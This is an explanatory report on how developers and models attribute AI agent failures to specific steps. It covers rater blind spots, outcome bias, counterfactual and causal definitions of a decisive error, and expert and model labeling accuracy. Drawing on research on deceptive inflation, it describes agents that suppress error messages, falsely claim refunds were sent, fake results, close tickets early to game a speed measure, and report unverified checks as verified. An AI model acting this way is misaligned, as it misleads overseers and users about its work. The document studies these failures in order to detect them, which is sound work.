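| Visible failure | 60 | 12 |
| Silent failure | 40 | 0.4 |
| Success | 900 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 21.4 |

The developer receives about 21 complaints, 12 of which concern a failure that the rater saw. Silent failures account for 40% of all failures but only about 2% of the complaints. About 9% of the runs without a complaint failed, compared with 10% of all runs, so a developer who treated the lack of a complaint as approval would label 88 failures as successes.

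The number of complaints is also a poor measure of progress. Raters treat a silent failure exactly like a success, so if the developer repaired all 40 silent failures, which are 40% of all failures, the expected number of complaints would still be 21.4. If a change to the agent instead made 30 of the visible failures silent without repairing any, expected complaints would fall by about a quarter, to 15.7.

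Selection can mislead a developer about causes in the same way. Suppose the outdated policy page caused 50 of the 100 failures, but only 10 of those were visible because customers rarely know the policy. The other 50 failures had various causes, and all were visible. Of the 12 complaints about failures that raters saw, 2 would come from the policy page and 10 from everything else. A developer who ranked causes by complaints would attribute one-sixth of the failures to the page, when it caused half of them.

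More ratings of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because silent failures would stay underrepresented. A random sample of all runs, rated or not, would represent them better. In a sample of 100, a reviewer would expect to find about 10 failures, 4 of them silent. The reviewer would need the current policy as well as the trace to recognize the failures that came from the old page.

### Training on what raters can see

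The change that cut complaints by hiding failures needn't be anyone's intention. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyzed what can happen when developers train an agent on ratings from people who see only part of each run, a condition known as partial observability. In their model, the rater sees some evidence, forms a belief about what happened, and scores the run at the value they expect it to have. Averaged over many runs, this gives:

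average score = average true value + average overrating − average underrating

Overrating is how far scores exceed the true value in runs that look better than they were, and underrating is how far scores fall below it in runs that look worse. Training raises the average score, which can happen through better work, more overrating, or less underrating.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the agent earns higher scores while raters overrate it more. In their example, an agent hits an error while installing software and suppresses the error message, so the log looks clean to the rater. In overjustification, raters underrate the agent less, but it does less valuable work because it spends effort making its good behavior visible. A refund agent might attach pages of records to every message to reassure customers who only wanted a number.

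Suppose training produces an agent that scores higher than the best possible agent although its work is worse. Because its true value is lower, the equation implies that its higher score must come from more overrating, less underrating, or both.

Suppose a completed refund is worth 10 points, a failed one is worth nothing, and the payment system fails in 20% of runs. An agent that reports every failure scores 8 on average, which is the true value of its work. Another agent always says it has sent the refund. Customers are 95% confident that this is true, so they score every run at 9.5, which is 9.5 points too high for the failed runs and half a point too low for the successful ones. Both agents complete the same number of refunds, but training on these scores favors the one that hides its failures.

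Developers can interpret feedback better if they know what each rater saw and account for it. Lang and colleagues show that this is sometimes enough to recover the true values, but that in other cases different values would produce the same feedback, so no amount of feedback can show which are right.

The argument is mathematical, and its examples are small formal environments with a model in place of the human rater. Rahman and colleagues found faked results, the sort of behavior the argument gives reason to worry about, but they did not investigate whether training on ratings caused it. Mittal and colleagues quote a Reddit user whose support agent was measured on how quickly it resolved tickets and learned to close them before customers confirmed the problem was fixed. That is a close parallel, but it is one person's account, and the agent exploited a speed measure rather than a human rating.

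### Judging a decision by its result

Raters who can see the whole trace may still judge a step by how the run ended. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of decisions made by others under uncertainty, such as whether to operate on a patient with a heart condition. They also told the students how each decision had turned out. Although the students had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had, they rated the thinking behind the same decision as worse when the outcome was bad. Yet when asked, students said that outcomes shouldn't count in such ratings.

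This bias could easily affect how a rater judges the harmless retry at step 9 of the refund run. If it had led the company to pay the customer twice, an operator reading the trace would probably call the same retry careless. Whether it was careless depends on what the agent could have checked at the time, such as whether the first request had gone through. A rater who knows that a run succeeded may also be too forgiving of a reckless step that happened to do no damage.

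Rahman and colleagues tried to prevent hindsight bias by telling annotators to judge each step on the information the agent had at the time. The rule is sensible, but the students in the 1988 experiments accepted much the same principle and didn't follow it. For the biology tasks, the annotators' screen also showed the correct answer beside the agent's, so they knew how the run had turned out while looking for its first mistake.

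None of the studies of agent users described above tests for outcome bias, deceptive inflation or overjustification in people's ratings. Outcome bias would be the easiest to test. Researchers could show two groups of operators the same refund run up to step 9, then show one group an ending with one payment and the other an ending with two, and compare how often each group blames the retry.

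## What it means for a step to have caused a failure

Calling step 3 the decisive error in the refund run implies that the run would have succeeded if the agent had acted differently there. Researchers have tried to make this kind of claim precise enough to apply to any run, but their definitions sometimes identify different steps as the cause of the same failure.

### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition that many later studies use. They wrote it for systems in which several agents take turns. A mistake is a pair (i, t), meaning that agent i took a wrong action, aₜ, at time t. To find out whether the mistake was decisive, one imagines replacing aₜ with a correct action, ãₜ, keeping everything before time t the same and letting the later steps adjust.

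Let τ be the original run and τ(i, t) the corrected one. Z is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that succeeds. Then:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0

Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise

So Δ is 1 when the original run failed and the corrected run would have succeeded, which makes the mistake a decisive error. If a run contains several, the earliest is the one to blame:

(i*, t*) = arg min t, over all pairs (i, t) with Δ(i, t) = 1

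Here "arg min t" means the pair with the smallest t.

The refund agent works alone, so only the step t matters. Redoing the arithmetic at step 7 leaves the quote wrong, so Δ is 0 and the operator's guess fails the test. Reading the current page at step 3 corrects the quote, so Δ is 1.

But the result for step 7 depends on what the correct action would have been. If the agent should have rechecked the policy before calculating, correcting step 7 also produces $192, and Δ is 1 there too. One could even replace the message at step 12 with one that quotes $192. The definition rules out some of these replacements by requiring that the original action was a mistake, but somebody has to decide whether it was before applying the formula. A developer who thinks an agent should always confirm a policy's date before quoting an amount will count step 7 as a mistake, while another will say the calculation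 was correct for the page the agent had read.

If both steps qualify, the rule selects step 3 because it came first. Other researchers break ties differently. *DeFA* (2026) compares how directly each candidate explains the failure. In its example, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. The method selects step 16. A similar comparison could favor step 7 in the refund run. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses a prompt that favors the first point that blocks recovery over the earliest deviation. In the refund run, that point might well be step 12, since the agent could still have corrected the figure until it told the customer.

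Zhang and colleagues' own labels don't follow the formula exactly. Three experts labeled the 184 failed runs in their collection, Who&When. The experts worked from the logs, so they had to imagine the effect of correcting a step. When several agents had made mistakes, they selected the most severe mistake, although the formula calls for the earliest decisive one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subjective.

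### When one correction isn't enough

Suppose the refund agent makes a second mistake and misreads the order total at step 5 as $200. It then quotes 50% of $200, or $100.

| Steps corrected | Refund quoted |
|---|---|
| None | $100 |
| Step 3 only | $160 |
| Step 5 only | $120 |
| Steps 3 and 5 | $192 |

Each mistake is enough to make the quote wrong, so correcting either one alone doesn't help. If the agent otherwise continues as before, Δ is 0 for both, and a run with two obvious mistakes has no decisive error. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions adjust "to ensure correctness", which suggests instead that correcting step 3 would also remove the misreading at step 5. Step 3 would then be the only decisive error. Under either interpretation, the developer doesn't learn that there are two mistakes to fix.

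Such cases may be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34 of 95 failed runs had a second, causally independent fault that also reached the failure.

Theories of actual causation, which ask what caused one particular event, handle these cases better. Halpern and Pearl (2013), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe a situation with variables and equations that show how each variable depends on the others. Halpern later modified their definition, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the modified version. Roughly, a set of facts X caused a failure if three conditions hold:

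1. X and the failure both occurred.
2. Changing X would have prevented the failure, perhaps while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X passes the same test.

In the run with two mistakes, neither step passes the test alone, but the two together do. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) points out that each part of a joint cause can count as a cause, as Halpern suggests. The developer therefore learns that both steps caused the failure, which is correct here.

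Holding variables at their actual values helps when one fault hides another. In a standard example, Jim is both stabbed and poisoned, but only one of these kills him. Similarly, an agent's messaging tool might have a bug that cuts any refund above $150 to $150. The bug had no effect in the original run because the agent quoted $120. But if the agent had read the current page, it would have calculated $192, and the tool would have cut that to $150. The run would still have failed, so step 3 isn't decisive.

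Halpern's definition lets us hold fixed what the tool actually did, which was to leave the amount unchanged. Reading the current page would then have given $192, so step 3 did cause the wrong quote. The developer needs to know this, and also that correcting step 3 alone won't get the customer the right refund.

### Repaired errors, omissions and repeated attempts

An error that the agent repairs usually isn't decisive, because removing it would leave the real cause in place. *CoLFA* (2026) has a language model judge the trace and instructs it to ignore errors that the agent corrected and exploratory steps from which it recovered. The method also distinguishes the step that introduced an error from those that passed it on. But a repaired error can still contribute to a failure by using up steps. If the refund agent had a limit of 12 steps and used four of them to undo a bad search, the search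 might be the reason it never finished.

Omissions are harder to locate because they don't happen at a particular step. The refund agent never checked whether the policy page was current, though it could have done so at almost any point from step 3 to step 12. Wang and colleagues describe a more extreme case from a simulated software company. An agent was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, and it could have checked the recipient at any of them.

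Halpern and Pearl's approach can treat an omission as a variable with the value "no", so a missing check can be a cause. But too many omissions qualify. For example, the operator didn't review the quote before it went out, and nobody deleted the old page. Deciding which omissions count requires a view about what each party should have done, which a causal test doesn't provide.

A long run may also contain several attempts at the same task, each with its own fatal error. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, describe a run with four such attempts. In the second, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem, so both were at fault. Ma and colleagues also found that several repairs could each fix the same run. They conclude that searching for a single responsible step or agent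 is often "ill-posed". This seems right for runs like theirs, where a developer would learn more from a list of workable repairs than from the earliest one.

### Agents that behave randomly

Because a model's outputs vary, one successful run after a correction proves little. It is more useful to ask how far the correction raises the probability of success. *ReplayRCA* (2026) measures this as:

effect = P(success | corrected action at step t) − P(success | original action at step t)

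The subtraction accounts for the chance that the agent would have recovered anyway. Suppose the refund agent quotes the right amount 90% of the time after reading the current page. After reading the old one, it notices the problem and recovers 30% of the time. Correcting that step therefore raises the agent's success rate by 60 percentage points.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) distinguishes correcting what the agent sees from undoing what the error did to the world. If the agent has already paid out $120, putting the current policy into its history doesn't reverse the payment. Measuring the full effect requires going back to a point before the error.

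Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tests a step by having the agent make the same decision again many times and continue from there. Repeating an early, harmless decision also makes the agent redo every later one, so the harmless step can appear to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome, whereas Zhang and colleagues select the earliest mistake that qualifies. In Shah's example, a customer's message tricks a support agent into issuing a refund against the rules. The call that issues the refund only carries out a decision made one step earlier, so Shah attributes the failure to that decision.

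Some failures occur only if two steps go wrong. Correcting either one prevents the failure, so both are decisive, but the earliest-error rule assigns all the blame to the earlier one. Shah divides the blame between them using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It averages how much each step adds to the probability of failure over every order in which the steps could be added.

Shah tried this on an artificial model with two such steps, each of which goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent decides afresh. If the agent makes both decisions afresh, the probability of failure is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Holding one step at its bad action raises the probability to 0.3, and holding both raises it to 1. A step adds 0.21 if it comes first in the order and 0.70 if second, an average of 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and roughly zero for an irrelevant third step.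 This is a good check of the arithmetic, but Shah validated the method only on artificial models.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures V(hₜ) on real coding tasks, where V(hₜ) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from its history after step t with only the steps it has left. The loss at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). In a failed run, V starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero, so the losses add up to that starting rate. If the refund agent's chance of success starts at 80% and falls to 30% when it opens the old page in step 3, that step accounts for 50 of the 80 percentage points lost, or 62.5%.

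Shen and colleagues restarted a coding agent an average of 331 times for each of 47 failed runs. In 17 runs, a single drop in the agent's success rate accounted for at least half of the total loss, while in the other 30 the loss was more spread out. A weaker agent showed a similar split, with 20 concentrated failures and 40 gradual ones. The largest drop tended to come early, and in 35 of the first agent's 47 runs it came no later than the first edit to the code. In one case, a search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 restarts to 0 in 32.

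These results are good evidence that many failures have no single decisive step, at least on tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. The method is less reliable at locating a decisive step. In simulations based on the measured curves, it found the exact location of the largest drop only 28% of the time. A drop also isn't necessarily a mistake, since a sensible search can lead somewhere unhelpful.

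### Contributing steps and the earliest deviation

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, abandon the requirement that correcting one step would rescue the run. Their reasons are that errors often compound, and that annotators can neither know the ideal replacement action nor rerun the agent from it. They call a step failure-contributing if it meets two conditions:

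- The action was wrong given the request and everything that had happened so far, because it contained a fabrication, used a tool incorrectly, or failed to handle a tool's error.
- The agent didn't correct the error later, and the error contributed to the failure.

This definition gives a set of steps, so it can include both mistakes in the $100 refund. It can also locate some omissions, since an agent that ignores an error message does so at a particular step. When an agent tries several different searches, the annotators treat the failed ones as normal exploration, but they mark repeats of a search that has already failed. The 88 failed runs they labeled had an average of 1.56 contributing steps and a maximum of 12. However, "contributed" is a causal claim, and the definition gives annotators no way to test it. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also allows several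 responsible steps and adds an ideal action for each, which at least shows what the annotator thinks the agent should have done.

Wang and colleagues look for the earliest fault that led to the final failure. Because they want to find where the error began, they include faults in tools and data sources as well as in an agent's decisions.

For the refund run, the definitions largely agree if the agent could have opened either policy page, but they differ if it could have opened only the old one.

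| Definition | Agent could open both pages | Agent could open only the old page |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error (Zhang and colleagues) | Step 3 | Probably none, because the agent had no correct page to read |
| Contributing steps (Yeh and colleagues) | Step 3, if opening the old page was a misuse of the tool | Probably none |
| Earliest deviation (Wang and colleagues) | Step 3, as a wrong decision | Step 3, as a fault in the environment |
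| Largest loss of success probability (Shen and colleagues) | Probably step 3 | None, because the agent had little chance from the start |

### Where errors entered in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failures from six multi-agent systems. Eighty-eight of the failures came from Who&When and seven from another public collection. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each trace in full and completed a record with 38 fields. The researchers have no figures for how well these records match human annotations, so most of the results are one model's reading of the traces.

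| Phase in which the error entered | Runs |
|---|---|
| Setting up the task | 13 |
| Planning | 24 |
| Carrying out an action | 34 |
| Interpreting a result | 10 |
| Checking the work | 9 |
| Recovering from a problem | 4 |
| Finishing | 1 |

Errors in the Who&When runs usually occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through. In 40 of the 95 failures, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 25, an agent fabricated something, such as a fact it hadn't looked up or a check it hadn't performed.

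In 37 of 88 runs, the earliest deviation came before the step that the Who&When experts had labeled decisive. The plan or list of facts in those runs usually already contained a wrong assumption, and the labeled step acted on it. The deviation and the labeled step were the same in 40 runs. In the other 11, the deviation came after the labeled step. Most of those labeled steps were real errors that the agents later repaired, so they probably weren't decisive by the experts' definition.

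In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. For example, one agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. So in most of these runs, a rater could reasonably blame either the original error or the later failure to notice it.

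The study also found a fault in the software around the agents. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs from a system called Magentic-One (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request and crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding program then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The experts blamed the coordinating agent in four of those 25 runs and another agent, usually the web-browsing agent, in the other 21. This result comes from a text search of all 184 Who&When runs, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgment. None of the 126 runs from the other type of system had the crash.

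Some of the runs counted in the 45% had already gone wrong before the crash, and the agents might have failed anyway, so the figure isn't the share of failures that the crash caused. When Claude looked for the earliest fault in each of the 95 runs, it placed only seven in the interfaces between agents and tools and one in the external environment. The two results are consistent because a crash at the end of a run can prevent a recovery even if the run went wrong earlier.

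### Causes outside the agent's steps

Zhang and colleagues' formula covers only agents and the times at which they act. An outdated policy page is neither, so the formula can't identify it as the cause, no matter how many runs fail because of it. *DCFA* (2026) defends the decisive error as the most actionable point for repair. That is reasonable when the agent's behavior needs to change, but not when something outside the agent needs to be fixed, as is probably true in the refund case.

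Vague instructions are another cause outside the agent. *AgentRx* (2026) has one category for tasks in which the agent never receives the information it needs, and another for requests that no available tool can fulfill. If a customer asks for "the usual refund", the agent may have no correct action at any step except to ask what the customer means.

Stale data can also come from inside the system. In *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026), agents received summaries written for earlier versions of their environment. Their failures shifted toward overlooking available tools, apparently because they relied on the summary instead of the current tool list.

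*LiveAgentBench* (2026) describes agents that planned the right steps but failed because a website had shut down or a tool couldn't read an audio or video file. Yeh and colleagues set aside 12 of their 100 failed runs before labeling because the agent hadn't caused the failure. Some of these involved a search service that always timed out, and others had empty logs. Excluding such runs makes sense when testing how well a method finds agents' mistakes, but a company that excluded them from its own failures would lose the evidence it needed to repair the search service.

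The share of failures with external causes is hard to estimate. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected 889 records of failures in agents' behavior, 668 of failures caused by external conditions and 36 of mixed cases. Most of the records came from GitHub, where programmers report software problems, and according to the paper, the counts don't show how often each kind occurs.

The operator who rates a run may be responsible for some of these conditions. If the operator in the refund case also maintains the policy pages, the comment "check your arithmetic" blames the agent instead of the operator's own old page. This can affect the rating even when the operator is honest, because people may look less hard for causes in their own work.

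Experiments give some reason to expect this. In *Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019), participants who imagined following bad advice felt less responsible for the result when the advice came from an intelligent machine than when it came from a human expert. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants judged a harmful outcome involving an AI system and its user, and gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and the user 45.

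The evidence on whom people blame is mixed. Some participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) blamed the human for giving the AI unclear instructions. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work in which people tended to blame a single party for bad outcomes, but whether they blamed the AI or the human varied. Blaming only one party would be a problem when both contributed, as when an operator has left an old page online and an agent has failed to check its date.

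These were mostly judgments about imagined situations or other people's interactions, so they can't show how often operators blame an agent for their own mistakes. A company can at least check the facts without relying on the operator's word. The policy page's edit history would show when it went out of date and who was maintaining it, and the search tool's settings would show whether the agent could have found the current page.

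## How reliably experts and models find the responsible step

A developer with the full trace and the policy page's edit history could probably attribute the $120 quote to step 3 within minutes, but many failures take far longer to diagnose. Researchers have asked experts to read hundreds of failed runs and name the responsible step, usually to create answer keys for testing automatic methods. In some of these studies, two or three people labeled the same run separately.

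These annotators had the full trace, written guidelines and plenty of time, and some had the right answer too. If two of them still choose different steps, a developer shouldn't expect an operator who saw only the result and clicked thumbs-down to find the responsible step more reliably.

### How often experts agree

Zhang and colleagues split the 184 failed runs in Who&When among three experts on AI agents, who spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labeling them, or about 27 minutes per run. The experts sometimes had to visit the websites the agents had used, because a log doesn't always show whether a page lacked the information or the agent missed it. Each expert flagged 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain. All three discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and each then reviewed another's labels. The process was careful, but only one expert initially labeled each run, so the results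 don't show how often two experts working alone would pick the same step.

Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, measured how well two annotators agreed on the earliest decisive error in a failed run. Their dataset, RootSE, contains 102 failed attempts by coding agents to fix or extend real software, averaging 51.7 steps. The annotators, each with three years of experience in software development, labeled every run separately. Their Cohen's kappa before any discussion was 0.78.

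Kappa adjusts the rate of agreement for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two people who each picked a step at random from a 50-step run would agree about 2% of the time. Because chance agreement is so low, a kappa of 0.78 means that the annotators chose the same step in roughly 78% of runs. They settled their disagreements by discussion, with a third expert to arbitrate.

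Wang and colleagues also tested some of the labels by replaying 30 randomly chosen runs. The annotators wrote a better version of the labeled step, without looking at the reference solution, and had the agent continue from there. The agent completed the task in all 30 runs. This result supports the labels more strongly than agreement alone does. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove the labeled step was the only cause of failure, and they report no comparison in which they corrected a different step or let the agent retry without a correction.

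RootSE is also a favorable sample. The researchers started with 500 runs and removed those with ambiguous tasks, tests that checked unstated requirements, or more than one failed test, since several failures might reflect separate mistakes. An operator can't exclude confusing failures this way.

In a pilot study for *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked three computer science undergraduates to judge whether each step of a failed run contained an error, rather than which step was responsible for the failure. The students read 50 runs, with 1,373 steps in total, and cited evidence for every error they marked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which allows for more than two raters, was 0.538. Even counting only the errors that all three students marked, the runs contained 381, an average of 7.6 per run.

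The annotators also judged whether each of the 331 errors that weren't decisive was repaired by the agent, persisted to the end, or made no difference. They agreed poorly on this judgment (kappa = 0.378). That is a problem for failure attribution, because an annotator who thinks the agent repaired an early error will blame a later one.

The pilot's annotators may have agreed at least as often as RootSE's despite their kappa of 0.538, because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement is much more likely when annotators judge a step right or wrong than when they pick one step out of 50. If each annotator marked 30% of steps as wrong, any two would agree on 58% of steps by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), and a kappa of 0.538 would correspond to agreement on about 81% of steps.

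Qi and colleagues then built a larger benchmark in which three annotators chose the decisive step in each run. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.91 for 400 customer-service runs and 0.67 for coding runs that averaged about 120 steps. The annotators had help from the correct task specification, the errors the final check had found, and the steps three language models had proposed. Those proposals could have steered them toward the same step.

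The figure for coding also excludes the hardest cases. The researchers dropped 24 of 110 runs because all three annotators had chosen different steps. In the remaining 86, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time. Including the 24 dropped runs lowers the rate to about 52%.

*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports raw agreement instead of kappa. Two researchers labeled each of 204 failed runs by computer-use agents and chose the same step in 85.8% of them before discussion. All the annotators belonged to the research team, and they could see a diagnosis proposed by an automatic debugger. They probably overruled it often, since the debugger's published results match the final labels less than a third of the time on the largest group of runs. But seeing the same proposal could still have raised their agreement.

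Two people given the answer agree on the responsible step about nine times in ten in customer-service runs of about 30 steps, but only about half the time in coding runs four times as long. The studies therefore don't yield a single error rate for experts.

### Three ways for a model to read a trace

Expert labeling takes 27 minutes per run, which is too slow for everyday use, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three methods on Who&When, mainly with GPT-4o.

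In the simplest method, the model reads the whole trace (all 12 steps in the refund run) and names the responsible agent and step. In the step-by-step method, the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. It would stop correctly at step 3 only if something indicated that the old policy page was unreliable. The third method is a binary search. The model picks the half of the trace that it judges to contain the mistake, then splits that half the same way until one step is left. This takes at most four decisions for 12 steps, but if the model first picks steps 7 to 12, it can't get back to step 3.

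Software assembled the teams of agents for 126 of the runs in Who&When, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps. The researchers tested each method with and without the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Right agent (average) | Right step, short runs, with answer | Right step, short runs, without answer | Right step, long runs, with answer | Right step, long runs, without answer |
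|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Whole trace | 53.5% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The paper's headline results are 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the responsible step, both averaged over all four conditions. The first comes from a method that reads the whole trace at once, and the second from a different method that goes through it step by step. On the short runs, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step when they weren't given the task's correct answer.

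Longer runs made the task even harder. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the labeled steps. The results are better if near misses count. On the Magentic-One runs, reading the whole trace placed the error within five steps of the label 43.1% of the time, which could save a developer a lot of reading.

### Methods from 2026

Later methods add structure to the search. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first has a model describe how the task should go. The model sees the request, the agents' roles, their tools and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between, so the agent's reasoning doesn't shape its expectations. It then summarizes the trace, marks suspicious steps, and labels how they relate, for example whether one step builds on another or corrects it. It shortlists three candidates and considers whether correcting each one would have led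 to the expected result. Finally, it compares its choice with the two steps on either side.

FALAT could work well in the refund run. The calculation at step 7 relies on the policy page from step 3, so the method would attribute the failure to step 3, provided the model's expectations for the agent included checking that the page was current. However, the model only predicts the effect of a correction, without rerunning the agent.

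TrajDebug, the method that Qi and colleagues propose, counts a step as an error only if it contains a statement or action that conflicts with something else in the trace, and the model must quote both. It then follows each error forward to check whether the agent resolved it and whether it affected the outcome. The quotation requirement should prevent many invented diagnoses. But if nothing in the refund trace contradicts the old policy page, the model has no conflict to quote and will probably miss step 3.

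TrajAudit, the method from Wang and colleagues, reduces how much of a long coding trace must be examined. A model reads the failing test and its error message and suggests which phase of the work to suspect. The software then hides the output of about 95% of the steps, keeping code changes and messages that contain words such as "error" or "exception". A second stage examines what is left and can reopen any hidden output it needs.

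The table below gives the share of runs in which each method chose exactly the labeled step. In these results, no method had access to the correct answer, but the models tested on RootSE had the failing test, which is far more informative than a thumbs-down.

| Failed runs | Steps per run | Best result from one prompt | Result from a purpose-built method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | 9 on average | 46.8% | 48.4% (TrajDebug) |
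| Who&When, Magentic-One runs | 52 on average | 27.6% | 29.1% (FALAT) |
| Customer service | 29 on average | 52.5% | 52.8% (TrajDebug) |
| Long coding tasks | 120 on average | 17.4% | 24.4% (TrajDebug) |
| RootSE coding tasks | 52 on average | 24.5% | 52.0% (TrajAudit) |
| Computer use, Claude's runs | Up to 50 | 23.6% | 29.2% (CUADebugger) |

FALAT also reached 46.0% on the short Who&When runs, using a different model from the one behind its 29.1%. These scores are much higher than the 2025 results, but much of the gain seems to come from better models. In the first three rows, the purpose-built method beat a single prompt to a strong model by only one or two runs. TrajDebug, however, got its results with a weaker model, Qwen3-235B, which scored 42.8% on customer service with prompting alone. Purpose-built methods help most on coding tasks, where traces are long and full of irrelevant output.

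*RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passes a trace through a language model and records the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) at each step. A second network, trained on 1,496 failed runs with a labeled cause and 1,044 successful ones, then ranks the steps. The researchers report that the method beat the strongest one they compared it with by 5.65 percentage points on the short Who&When runs and by 9.19 on the Magentic-One runs.

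Their preliminary analysis helps explain why the task is hard. In the model's final layer, the activations for the responsible step were very similar to those for the step before it and for other steps in the run. The mistake that matters often looks like ordinary work when the agent makes it. Training a network on labels can bring out a difference, but the network also learns any mistakes in the labels.

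All of these scores measure agreement with a human-written answer key. The two RootSE annotators agreed in about 78% of runs, so 78% is a better benchmark than 100% for TrajAudit's 52%, which is still about 26 percentage points lower.

### Blaming a step that came too late

When TrajAudit chose the wrong step, 81% of its choices came after the labeled one, by an average of 14.5 steps. It was least accurate on early errors. When the labeled step was in the first fifth of a run, accuracy was 19% to 26%, depending on the model, compared with 54% to 57% for errors near the middle.

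Wang and colleagues suggest that a mistake in the middle of a run is easier to find because the model can compare the sound work before it with the faulty work after it. An early mistake leaves almost no sound work to compare, since every later step depends on it. When an agent settled on a mistaken plan before changing any code, TrajAudit tended to mark the first change that carried out the plan as the mistake. Human raters have similar difficulty when they notice a symptom and search backward for its cause.

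A model can also find the responsible step without explaining the failure correctly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, TrajAudit chose the labeled step in 55.9% of runs, and its explanation matched the annotators' in 45.9%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 52.0% and 52.9%. On the computer-use runs, CUADebugger's best result for naming both the right step and the right type of error, out of 30 types, was 19.4%, so a developer who acted on its diagnoses would start with the wrong step, the wrong type of error or both about four times in five.

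### When several models agree

A developer could try to avoid these errors by asking three models and trusting the diagnosis when all three agree. How well this works depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

Suppose each of three models finds the responsible step in a 12-step run half the time and otherwise picks one of the other 11 steps at random. If their choices are independent, all three pick the right step in 12.5% of runs and the same wrong step in about 0.1%, so a unanimous answer is right 99% of the time. Now suppose that in half of all failures, all three pick the same conspicuous symptom instead of the responsible step, and in the other half all three are right. Each model is still right half the time, but the models always agree, so a unanimous answer is also right only half the time.

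Real models are somewhere in between. When Qi and colleagues asked three models to propose steps for the 400 customer-service runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the final human label in 76.8% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 53.2%. These two models therefore chose different steps in at least 94 runs, even though both had the correct specification and the details of the failure, so models don't always make the same mistakes. But TrajAudit tended to choose steps that came too late with several different models, so there is reason to expect some shared errors.

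Experts and models can also agree because both must choose from the same limited set of answers. In the Magentic-One runs, all three of the 2025 methods named the web-browsing agent most often, as the experts had. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods are more useful for finding patterns across many runs than for diagnosing a single one. That is probably true for choosing which agent to inspect. But both the experts and the models had to name an agent, so neither tally could include the content-filter crash that a later study found in 26 of those 58 runs. More annotators following the same instructions could not have recorded it either.

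Agreement among people or models reading the same trace can show that a diagnosis doesn't depend on one reader's quirks. But they may all be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and the correctness of the diagnosis depends on that.

### What the right answer or a user's comment adds

A correction such as "the refund should be $192" gives a model the right answer. Zhang and colleagues write that having the answer improved their results in every case, but their table shows mixed results for naming the step. The answer always helped the model name the agent. For naming the step, it raised the step-by-step method's score from 15.3% to 25.5% on short runs, but on long runs the method scored slightly lower with the answer (7.0%) than without it (8.8%). The difference on long runs amounts to about one run, so the answer may have made no difference there.

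Qi and colleagues also tested the models that had proposed steps to their annotators, this time without the task specification and the failure details.

| Model | Customer service, trace only | Customer service, with answer and details | Long coding tasks, trace only | Long coding tasks, with answer and details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.5% | 76.8% | 17.4% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 64.5% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
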